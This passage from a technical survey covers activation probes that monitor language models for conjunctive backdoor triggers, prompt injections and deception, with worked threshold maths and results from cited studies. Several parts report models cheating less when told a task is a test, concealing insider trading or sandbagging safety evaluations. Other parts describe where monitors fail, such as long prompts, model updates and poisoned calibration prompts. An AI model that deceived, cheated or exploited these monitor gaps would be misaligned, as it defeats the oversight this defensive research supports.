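| Code only, neither | A + B/2 > 0.875 | 71% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Code only, year only | A + B > 1.5 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All three | A + B > 1.33 | 12% | 12% | 0.9% |

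Training on both near-misses gives the rule with the widest margin. Adding easy prompts, where neither condition holds, makes the rule worse because they pull the harmless average toward (0, 0), which lowers the threshold. If near-misses make up only 1% of the harmless training prompts, the threshold is 1.005, and the probe still flags 49% of near-misses. A developer who uses the midpoint rule should therefore give near-misses most of the weight or set the threshold separately. Logistic regression is less sensitive to easy prompts because examples far from the boundary have little effect on it.

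Leaving the exception out of the training prompts does more damage. One example is the model that writes insecure code when someone asks for code (now A) unless the prompt mentions a review (now B). If no training prompt mentions a review, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the probe learns A > 0.5. It then flags 99.4% of the coding requests that mention a review, although the model writes secure code for all of them. Moving the threshold can't help, because these prompts get the same scores as the triggering ones.

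If half of the harmless training prompts are coding requests that mention a review, the harmless average moves to (0.5, 0.5). The difference between the averages becomes (0.5, −0.5), which supplies the missing negative weight. The midpoint rule is now A − B > 0.5, and the error on the exceptional prompts falls to 3.9%.

### Matched examples for prompt-injection probes

Real probes show the same pattern. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker places in emails, files or other material for an AI agent to read. These attacks don't have a conjunctive trigger, but the study tested what happens when the harmless examples match the harmful ones in all but one respect.

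The usual training data come from attacked runs, where moments when the agent has just read an injection are labeled positive and all other moments negative. On this kind of data, a simple classifier given only seven numbers about position and length in the conversation, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. A probe could therefore score well without detecting injections.

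The researchers added two kinds of harmless examples. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table gives the median false positive rates for six open models, in applications included in the probes' training data.

| Added to the usual training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
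|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Each addition mainly fixed the error it targeted, and extra harmless data from other positions helped much less than the same number of twins. Lowering the false positive rates didn't reduce detection. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal traffic, the probe trained on the full set, which also included attacks in plain text, caught a median 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

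The improvement carried over only partly to new material. When the researchers put the harmless notices into two attack formats that had appeared only in real attacks in the training data, the probe wrongly flagged 49% of them. In new applications it raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for a standard probe. A developer will probably need near-misses for each form that a condition can take.

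### Covering every combination

A developer who suspects a particular trigger can build the dataset from its truth table:

1. List the suspected conditions, including any that might cancel the behavior.
2. Write prompts for every combination of conditions, or "cell", and label each prompt by what the model actually does.
3. Within each cell, vary features that shouldn't matter, such as language, length, tone and the order of the conditions.
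4. Keep whole combinations out of training and use them as tests. For example, leave out every French coding request dated 2024.
5. Report the error rate for each cell, along with the number of prompts in it.

Labeling by behavior matters because the model may not have learned the exact rule its trainers intended. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes models with hidden behaviors, one of which appears only when a prompt meets two conditions. Their training data contained as many near-misses as triggering examples, to make the models learn the condition more precisely. A model trained on fewer near-misses might misbehave on some of them, and a probe's alarms on those prompts would be correct.

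If nobody varies the irrelevant features, the probe may rely on them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They removed training examples that a classifier could label from individual words such as "minor". Their probe still flagged a question about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

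The fourth step holds out whole combinations because a random test sample contains the same shortcuts as the training data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) gives an extreme example, from tests of detectors that read records of an agent's actions instead of its activations. One text classifier had an AUROC of 0.999 on the benchmark it was trained on but 0.520 on another, because it had learned how the first benchmark generated its examples.

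Leaving out an entire cell of the truth table is a harder test, which the probe may understandably fail. In the simplified model, a probe trained without year-only prompts flags 71% of them. Such a failure shows which examples to add to the training set.

Each added condition doubles the number of cells (combinations of met and unmet conditions), but a trigger with ten conditions has only ten kinds of near-miss, in which exactly one condition is unmet. Most errors occur in those ten cells, so a developer with limited time can write many prompts for them and fewer for the rest.

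Examples of the full trigger may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of equal numbers of each class raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Doubling the positives with synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made the probes worse. Neither task involved a conjunction, so it is unclear how few positives are enough when most negatives are near-misses.

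A few examples from the setting where the probe will run can also help. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations, then added labeled examples from the target datasets. As few as 32 of these examples noticeably improved performance. The synthetic data still helped when 256 target examples were available.

### From error rates to alarms

Even a probe with the right weights can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that out of a million prompts, 10 meet both conditions, 10,000 are near-misses, and the rest meet neither. The probe's score is A + B, and the noise along each direction is 0.2, so the noise in the score is about 0.28. The average triggered prompt scores one point higher than the average near-miss, which gives an AUROC of 99.4% against near-misses.

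At the midpoint threshold of 1.5, the probe catches 9.6 of the 10 triggers on average but also flags 3.9% of the near-misses, or about 385. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore only 2.4%.

| Threshold | Triggers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5,200 | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 9.6 | 385 | 2.4% |
| 1.75 | 8.1 | 40 | 17% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 2.25 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 97% |

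The probe learns a threshold of 1 if its training data contain no near-misses. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 removes nearly all the false alarms but makes the probe miss half of the triggers. The best choice depends on how bad a missed trigger is compared with a false alarm. If missing a trigger is as bad as 100 false alarms, 1.75 is the best of these five thresholds.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, uses weights of this kind to choose a threshold. It gives a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The low weight on the security questions makes sense if they are rare and an occasional false alarm on them is acceptable. But rare inputs can still cause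 most of the false alarms, as in the example above, where near-misses make up 1% of the prompts and cause practically all the false alarms at thresholds of 1.5 and above.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect with a detector whose AUROC was 0.879. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 7.6%. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were designed to look suspicious. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the harmless sessions used to calculate it.

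A probe can have a high average AUROC and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch when the false positive rate is kept low. The high-stakes probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best language model prompted or fine-tuned for the same task caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms at that threshold would be correct.

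### Adding a slower check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms without a stricter threshold. Suppose a slower classifier examines every prompt the probe flags at a threshold of 1.5, and confirms 95% of the real triggers and 1% of the near-misses. Together they catch 9.1 of the 10 triggers with about four false alarms, a precision of 70%. The probe alone reaches this precision only at a threshold of about 2, where it catches five of the 10. The slower classifier reads about 395 prompts out of a million, which takes less than seven minutes at one second each.

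This calculation assumes that the near-misses that fool the probe are no harder for the second classifier than other near-misses. If the classifier wrongly confirms 20% of them instead of 1%, there are 77 false alarms and precision drops to 11%, so ideally the two stages make different mistakes.

Anthropic built a system of this kind to stop Claude from giving dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

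In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier system without the probe had refused 0.38%. These figures don't give the precision, since some flagged queries may have been harmful. The design cost about one-fortieth as much to run as examining every exchange with a single large classifier. Testers found one serious way around the system in roughly 198,000 attempts. The probe's errors were also more independent of the classifier's than the errors of two classifiers of different sizes were of each other, which helps explain why combining the probe and the classifier worked well.

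A cascade can also send only the uncertain cases to the slower check. The Gemini system accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade's weighted error was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large. For a rare conjunction, accepting high scores without a check works only if near-misses almost never score that high. In the worked example, five out of six alarms would still be false at a threshold of 1.75.

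Near-miss training reduces the number of tool outputs that need the slower second-stage check. At the default threshold, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe sent about 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, while the probe trained with matched examples sent about 74,000. At one second per check, that cut the checking time from 88 hours to 21. But part of this difference came from a better classifier. A stricter threshold also hid much of the standard probe's weakness. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal traffic, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes instead of 98%, and the probe trained with matched examples flagged 2%.

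### Long inputs and repeated readings

A probe that works well on short prompts can miss the signal in a long one. The Gemini researchers tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of which was harmless computer code. A request that takes up 1,000 of those tokens has only about a thousandth of the weight in an average over the whole prompt. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant. The table compares ways of combining the readings from each token.

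| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | False alarms on short, attack-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
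| Attention probe, highest-scoring short window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Scoring short windows and keeping the highest score worked nearly as well and needed no long training prompts. All these probes were trained partly on harmless security questions, but they still flagged such questions far more often than ordinary short prompts, for which the false positive rate was about 1% or less. The researchers don't report results for probes trained without those questions, so we can't tell how much including them helped.

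When the alarm uses the highest score, any harmless passage in a task can raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false positive rate per reading becomes 40% for a task with ten independent readings. The increase would be smaller in a real prompt because readings from neighboring tokens aren't independent. A developer should still set the threshold using whole tasks instead of single tokens.

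Labels for whole conversations create another difficulty. If two conversations begin identically and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for the shared beginning toward 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving most of the training weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens to keep isolated spikes from raising the alarm. The same approach could suit a conjunction whose conditions appear one after another, since everything before the last condition is a near-miss.

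### How many near-misses a threshold needs

Low false positive rates take many examples to verify. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples, Gao's formula gives the number needed to be confident, with error probability δ, that the true false positive rate is at most α:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, m is 59. It rises to 299 for a limit of 1% and to about 15,000 for 0.02%, which is the rate on near-misses at a threshold of 2 in the worked example. The examples have to be near-misses, because scores on easy prompts are almost no help in predicting scores on near-misses. Fifty rewordings of one near-miss also don't count as fifty independent examples.

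The guaranteed limit on false alarms holds only if the probe is used on the same kind of inputs that were used to set the threshold. In Gao's test on prompt injections, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20%. One probe in the same test had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe action.

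Updating the monitored model can also invalidate a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the models with newer versions in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest increase was from 1% to 15%, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again restored the intended false positive rate. Those prompts need protection from tampering. If an attacker replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

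For a conjunction, the stored prompts should include near-misses, which meet one condition but not the other. If an update raised every score in the worked example by 0.25, false alarms at the 1.5 threshold would increase from 385 to about 1,900 per million prompts. A developer who counted alarms on 1,000 stored prompts that met neither condition would almost certainly see none before or after the update.

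## When a nonlinear probe does better

A linear probe is enough for plain conjunctions and exceptions, even if the model never combines their conditions. In principle, a developer needs a nonlinear probe only for rules that aren't linearly separable, such as a mismatch (exactly one of two conditions holds) or one alarm that covers several separate triggers. Even then, a linear probe works if the network has already computed the needed combination.

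A nonlinear probe can multiply readings, compare each reading with its own threshold, or select which tokens to use. This flexibility also lets it fit accidental patterns in the training data. In published tests, nonlinear probes have usually beaten linear ones by about a point on familiar data, with mixed results on unfamiliar data.

### Detecting a mismatch with one product

Suppose a model misbehaves when the role a user claims differs from the role on record. A holds if the user claims to be an administrator, and B holds if the record lists the user as one. If a and b are the probe's readings of the two conditions, a single product is enough:

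score = a + b − 2ab

| a | b | a + b | 2ab | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The threshold is ½. Rearranging the formula shows how the probe handles noise:

score = ½ − 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

The score exceeds ½ when one reading is above ½ and the other is below it. The probe therefore makes a mistake only if noise pushes exactly one of the readings across ½. With noise of 0.2 in each reading, this happens 1.2% of the time.

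By comparison, a linear probe's error is about 15% even when the network has stored "A and B" along a third direction. A product can therefore help even where a linear probe works in principle.

A sum of products can also detect separate triggers. Without noise, ab + cd exceeds ½ exactly when A and B both hold or C and D both hold.

### Separate thresholds for a noisy conjunction

A nonlinear rule can also reduce errors on a plain conjunction. A linear probe adds the readings, so it adds their noise too. If the detector raises an alarm only when every reading is above ½, a near-miss causes a false alarm only if noise pushes the reading for the one missing condition above ½.

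| Conditions | Linear probe: near-misses flagged | Linear probe: triggers missed | Separate thresholds: near-misses flagged | Separate thresholds: triggers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 13% | 13% | 0.6% | 3.1% |

An exception works the same way, but the detector requires the reading for A to be above ½ and the reading for B to be below it. A developer who knows the conditions can build this detector from ordinary linear probes, one for each condition. If the developer has only examples labeled "triggered" and "not triggered", a nonlinear probe has to learn the separate conditions itself, which takes more data. If the model has already computed the conjunction, separate thresholds have no advantage over a linear probe that reads that signal.

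### Types of nonlinear probe

A quadratic probe adds products of activations to the linear score. A vector with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million pairs of entries, and a full quadratic probe needs a weight for each. A low-rank version uses a small number of squared readings instead:

score = linear score + λ₁(u₁ · z)² + λ₂(u₂ · z)² + … + λ_R(u_R · z)²

Here z is the activation vector, each u is a direction that the probe learns, and each λ is a learned weight. The squares can still produce a product, because

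ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

so two squares are enough for the mismatch above, if training finds the right directions.

A neural-network probe passes several weighted sums through a nonlinear function such as ReLU and then takes a weighted sum of the results. Two neurons can detect a mismatch with max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1). More neurons let the probe learn more complicated boundaries but make its weights harder to interpret.

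A multi-plane probe consists of several linear probes joined by "or", which suits separate triggers. It can also detect a mismatch by checking whether a − b > ½ or b − a > ½. However, with noise of 0.2 it flags 7.7% of harmless inputs and misses 3.9% of triggers, so it is less accurate than the product. Each extra plane adds another chance of a false alarm. If a prompt meets one condition from each of two triggers, either probe may fire by mistake, which raises the error rate from 3.9% to 7.6%.

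*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) trains such planes together. The region on the allowed side of every plane is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the detector treats everything inside it as safe. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) explains that training pushes each unsafe example across at least one plane, and that an extra term favors using all the planes.

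| Probe, for activations with 4,096 entries | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,100 |
| 16 planes | 66,000 |
| Neural network with 64 neurons | 262,000 |
| Quadratic with 64 squares | 266,000 |
| Full quadratic | 8.4 million |

All of these probes are tiny compared with the language model they monitor. The main drawback of a larger probe is that it needs more training examples.

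### Combining tokens and layers

The probes above work on a single vector, but each condition may be readable only at a different token. In an attention probe with several heads, one head can attend to the year near the start of a prompt while another attends to the coding request near the end, and the probe can add their outputs.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* introduces a variant called MultiMax, in which each head outputs its highest value across all tokens and the probe adds up these maxima. This suits conjunctions whose parts are far apart, but it can't represent an exception that appears later in the text. Additional tokens can't lower a maximum, so mentioning a security review at the end of a prompt can't reduce the probe's score. An attention head, by contrast, can learn to find that mention and give it a negative value.

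How a probe combines tokens can matter more than whether it is nonlinear at each token. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 70% of known jailbreaks, while an attention probe missed 2.4%. A linear probe that used its highest running average missed 3% but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 3.3% for the attention probe.

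Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of combining tokens on one Llama model, using the last token, a plain average or learned attention. The best choice depended on the behavior and the data.

A probe can also combine layers, which may help if a model represents one condition most clearly in an early layer and the other in a later one. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) compresses the activations from each layer and passes them as a sequence through a small transformer. A simpler approach may be enough for a conjunction. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that Anthropic's production probe joins the vectors from different layers end to end. A linear probe on the result can add readings from any of those layers.

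### Truncated polynomial classifiers

The most thorough test of products in a safety monitor comes from Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and adds squares, cubes and higher powers of learned readings, up to the fifth. They train it one step at a time:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe and freeze its weights.
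2. Add 64 squared readings and train only their weights, so that they correct the linear probe's errors.
3. Freeze those weights too, then repeat with the third, fourth and fifth powers.

Because each stage works as a classifier on its own, the monitor can stop early on easy inputs. It converts the score so far into a probability of harm and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, it stops below 20% or above 80% and otherwise computes the next term. With suitable cut-offs, the monitor was often about as accurate as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

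Early exits could make the monitor miss a rare mismatch. Suppose 1% of the training prompts are mismatches, split evenly between the two kinds, and the harmless prompts are split evenly between "both" and "neither". The linear stage then learns nothing about A or B and gives every prompt a 1% probability of harm. With a cut-off of 20%, every prompt exits as harmless before the monitor computes a product. Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would avoid this, since the linear stage would then give every prompt a 50% probability, which is above the cut-off.

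Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to evade safety measures. The separate test set has about 1,700 prompts. The table shows F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five training runs. The neural network has about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Monitored model | Linear | Neural network | Fifth-degree polynomial |
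|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by up to 1.4 points and the neural network by up to 0.7. For Llama, a simpler probe that used only squared readings did slightly better than the polynomial, at 84.8. The polynomial's advantage over the linear probe was much larger for some kinds of harm. On one layer of Gemma, its accuracy was almost ten points higher for prompts about individuals' private information and for prompts about stereotypes and discrimination.

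These gains don't show that the probe detected conjunctions. "Harmful prompt" is a broad category, and the polynomial may have helped by covering several of its subtypes at once, much as it could cover separate triggers. The researchers also measured how much each pair of activations contributed to the score for a request to build a nuclear bomb. The largest contributions were only 0.005 out of a total of about 18, so no single pair stood out as representing "instructions and bomb".

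### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Quadratic terms were less successful in Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes partly on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They compared logistic regression with several alternatives:

- a probe based on the difference between class averages;
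- a probe restricted to two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is negated;
- a method that repeatedly finds and removes a linear direction;
- a quadratic version of the truncated polynomial classifier;
- a linear probe that reads the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"

A seventh probe was trained on half of each test set to estimate how well the lies could be separated at best. The table gives AUROCs for the linear (logistic regression) and quadratic probes at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

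| What the model lies about | Mistral, linear | Mistral, quadratic | Gemma, linear | Gemma, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Having dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The quadratic terms made the Mistral probe worse on average. They helped on Gemma, but nearly all the improvement came from lies about dangerous knowledge, where the AUROC rose from below chance to about chance, so the probe still could not detect these lies.

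The best-case probe's results suggest that the main problem was the training data. That probe was also linear, but it averaged 0.93 on Mistral and 0.77 on Gemma. It read the activations after the follow-up question, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, they show that a linear probe could separate many of these lies when trained on examples of the same kind.

Moustafa and colleagues used only logistic regression to compare the three types of lie. The best type to train on varied with the test set and the layer, and the full mixture was never the best. This could mean that one linear probe struggles to cover several kinds of deception. A nonlinear probe might help, but the study didn't test nonlinear probes on each type separately.

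Several linear probes may be a better solution. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching a different linear probe to each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. However, targeted probes often beat the baseline on synthetic data when the kind of deception was known in advance.

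Training several planes together doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a single linear probe with a detector that applies a ReLU layer and then uses 16 planes. Before any further training of the models, both detectors distinguished harmful from benign activations about equally well. The linear probes had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89 on the two models tested for harmfulness, which left some room for improvement.

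### Testing for overfitting

A flexible probe can memorize its training examples. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that if a trigger is complicated enough to look random, nonlinear probes can only memorize examples, though they may help with simpler triggers. Oldfield and colleagues used a large dataset, and they warn that their polynomials may need stronger safeguards against overfitting when examples are scarce, as they usually are for a rare trigger.

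Linear probes can overfit too. If each training example has more activation values than there are training examples, as in Marks's experiment, a linear probe can generally fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Developers should judge both kinds of probe on prompts that weren't used to train either.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, adds a test with random labels. The developer trains the same type of probe on the real labels and on random ones, and compares the results. Barez and colleagues give the measure as

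selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

Suppose a neural-network probe scores 96% on the real labels and 80% on random ones, while a linear probe scores 93% and 55%. The linear probe has the higher selectivity, meaning a larger gap between its two scores (38 points against 16), so its accuracy is better evidence about the model's activations. When the probes classify whole prompts, the random labels must be assigned by something that recurs in the test set, such as the topic. Otherwise, no probe could do better than chance on the random task.

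In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on identifying parts of speech, linear probes and bilinear probes, which use products, were more selective than neural networks of similar accuracy. A quadratic probe's flexibility may therefore be easier to control than a neural network's. Selectivity also depends on the activations, because they affect how easy the labels are to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one.

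The performance of nonlinear probes also varies more with the random seed used in training. The Gemini researchers trained each design 100 times and found especially large variation among nonlinear probes. Comparing the best of many nonlinear probes with one linear probe would exaggerate the nonlinear design's advantage. For a fair comparison, both designs should be trained the same number of times, and the median result should be reported as well as the best.

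### Did the model or the probe combine the conditions?

A nonlinear probe may compute the conjunction itself instead of finding it in the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input. In the simplified model, a probe with a product term detects role mismatches with the same 1.2% error whether or not the language model has a backdoor that depends on them.

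A probe that combines the conditions itself is good enough if the developer knows the trigger and wants to block it. But its success is not evidence that the model has a backdoor. To test for a backdoor, the developer can train the same type of probe on a version of the model without the suspected backdoor, and train a strong classifier on the text alone. If these do just as well, the original probe has detected nothing specific to the model's misbehavior.

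Prompts on which the trigger fails can also help show what a probe detects. If the 2024 coding model sometimes writes secure code even though both conditions hold, a probe that detects the model's decision should give those prompts lower scores, while one that detects only the year and the topic will still flag them.

### Gains on new data

A nonlinear probe's advantage can disappear when the data change. On Oldfield and colleagues' validation set, which came from the same collection as the training data, the polynomial probe for Qwen beat the linear probe by 1.9 points. On the test set, the difference was 0.04 points.

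The advantage remained, however, when Oldfield and colleagues tested their Gemma probes on ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests. The polynomial probe flagged 8.0% of harmless requests and caught 82% of toxic ones, while the linear probe flagged 12.5% and caught 79%. The polynomial probe also did better on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, with an F1 of 69.0 compared with 66.3.

One can check this by comparing the two probes on held-out combinations of conditions and on several datasets that differ from the training data. Their thresholds should be set so that both have the same false positive rate, since a threshold that suits one probe may disadvantage the other.

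### No direct test on conjunctive triggers

No published study appears to have compared linear and nonlinear probes on conjunctive triggers in isolation. Oldfield and colleagues classified harmful prompts, and Moustafa and colleagues classified lies, so neither reports results for near-misses of a known trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* comes closest, since one of its backdoors is conjunctive, but it tests a method for ranking groups of prompts by how unusual their activations are. The conjunctive backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Calm prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 5.0 above it. Neither group triggers the backdoor, so the method is also sensitive to near-misses. This helps with finding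 the trigger but would cause false alarms in a monitor.

Researchers could compare the probes directly by planting a conjunction, a mismatch and a pair of separate triggers in copies of the same model, then training each type of probe on the same examples, including near-misses. Nonlinear probes might be less necessary than the simplified model implies, since Marks's linear probes for mismatches were nearly perfect in LLaMA-2-13B.

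## Detecting deception that appears only in some contexts

A program could check for most planted triggers, such as a year or a Latin phrase. Misbehavior that nobody planted can instead depend on the model's judgments, such as whether it is being tested or whether a lie would help it finish a task. Nobody has written these conditions down, so a developer can't look them up or be sure how many there are.

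*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The pattern in Fable 5.2 is an example of an exception, since the model sometimes cheats when a shortcut is available unless it thinks the task is a test. However, peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment.

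Judgments like these come in degrees. Suppose *a* measures how much the situation favors cheating and *b* how strongly the model suspects a test, both from 0 to 1, and the model cheats when *a* − *b* > 0.5. With *a* at 0.9, it cheats if *b* is 0.1 but not if *b* is 0.5. Graded values can put *a* − *b* arbitrarily close to the threshold, so even slight noise causes some errors, whereas yes/no values would keep it at least 0.5 away. The developer also can't set *b* directly, the way they can change a prompt's date from 2023 to 2024. They can only change things that might influence the model's suspicion.

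Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses context-dependent misalignment separately from pervasive misalignment. It argues that the expected harm from undiscovered cases of severe context-dependent misalignment is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

If the conditions are unknown, a developer can try to detect the deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes using two datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

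The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still did not consider this sufficient for a robust defense. One reason for caution is that the 1% applies only to chat unrelated to deception. The probe might more often flag honest answers in situations that reward lying, such as when a trading agent admits to using a tip.

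Lies told on instruction may also differ from lies a model tells unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a fact and asked a question about it. Some prompts told the model to lie. Others only gave it an incentive to lie, and a second language model labeled the answers to those prompts. The table shows how well linear probes transferred between the two kinds of lie.

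| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 |

Most developers would train a monitor on instructed lies, which are easy to produce, and then need it to catch spontaneous ones, but this combination is the weakest.

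These scores come from the answer's tokens. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of only 0.604. The defection probes for sleeper agents worked at that token, so a monitor modeled on them could miss spontaneous lies. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that a monitor should check the answer as well as the prompt.

### A larger collection of falsehoods

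*Telling FIBS*, from the research organization FAR.AI, tests whether more data and larger probes help. It defines the target as a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false, which avoids having to judge the model's intentions. The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half with a falsehood and half without. In nearly all of them, the conversation or common knowledge shows whether the statement is false, so the same labels work for any competent model.

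About 76% of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?"

| Earlier answer | Reply to the follow-up | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive | No | No |

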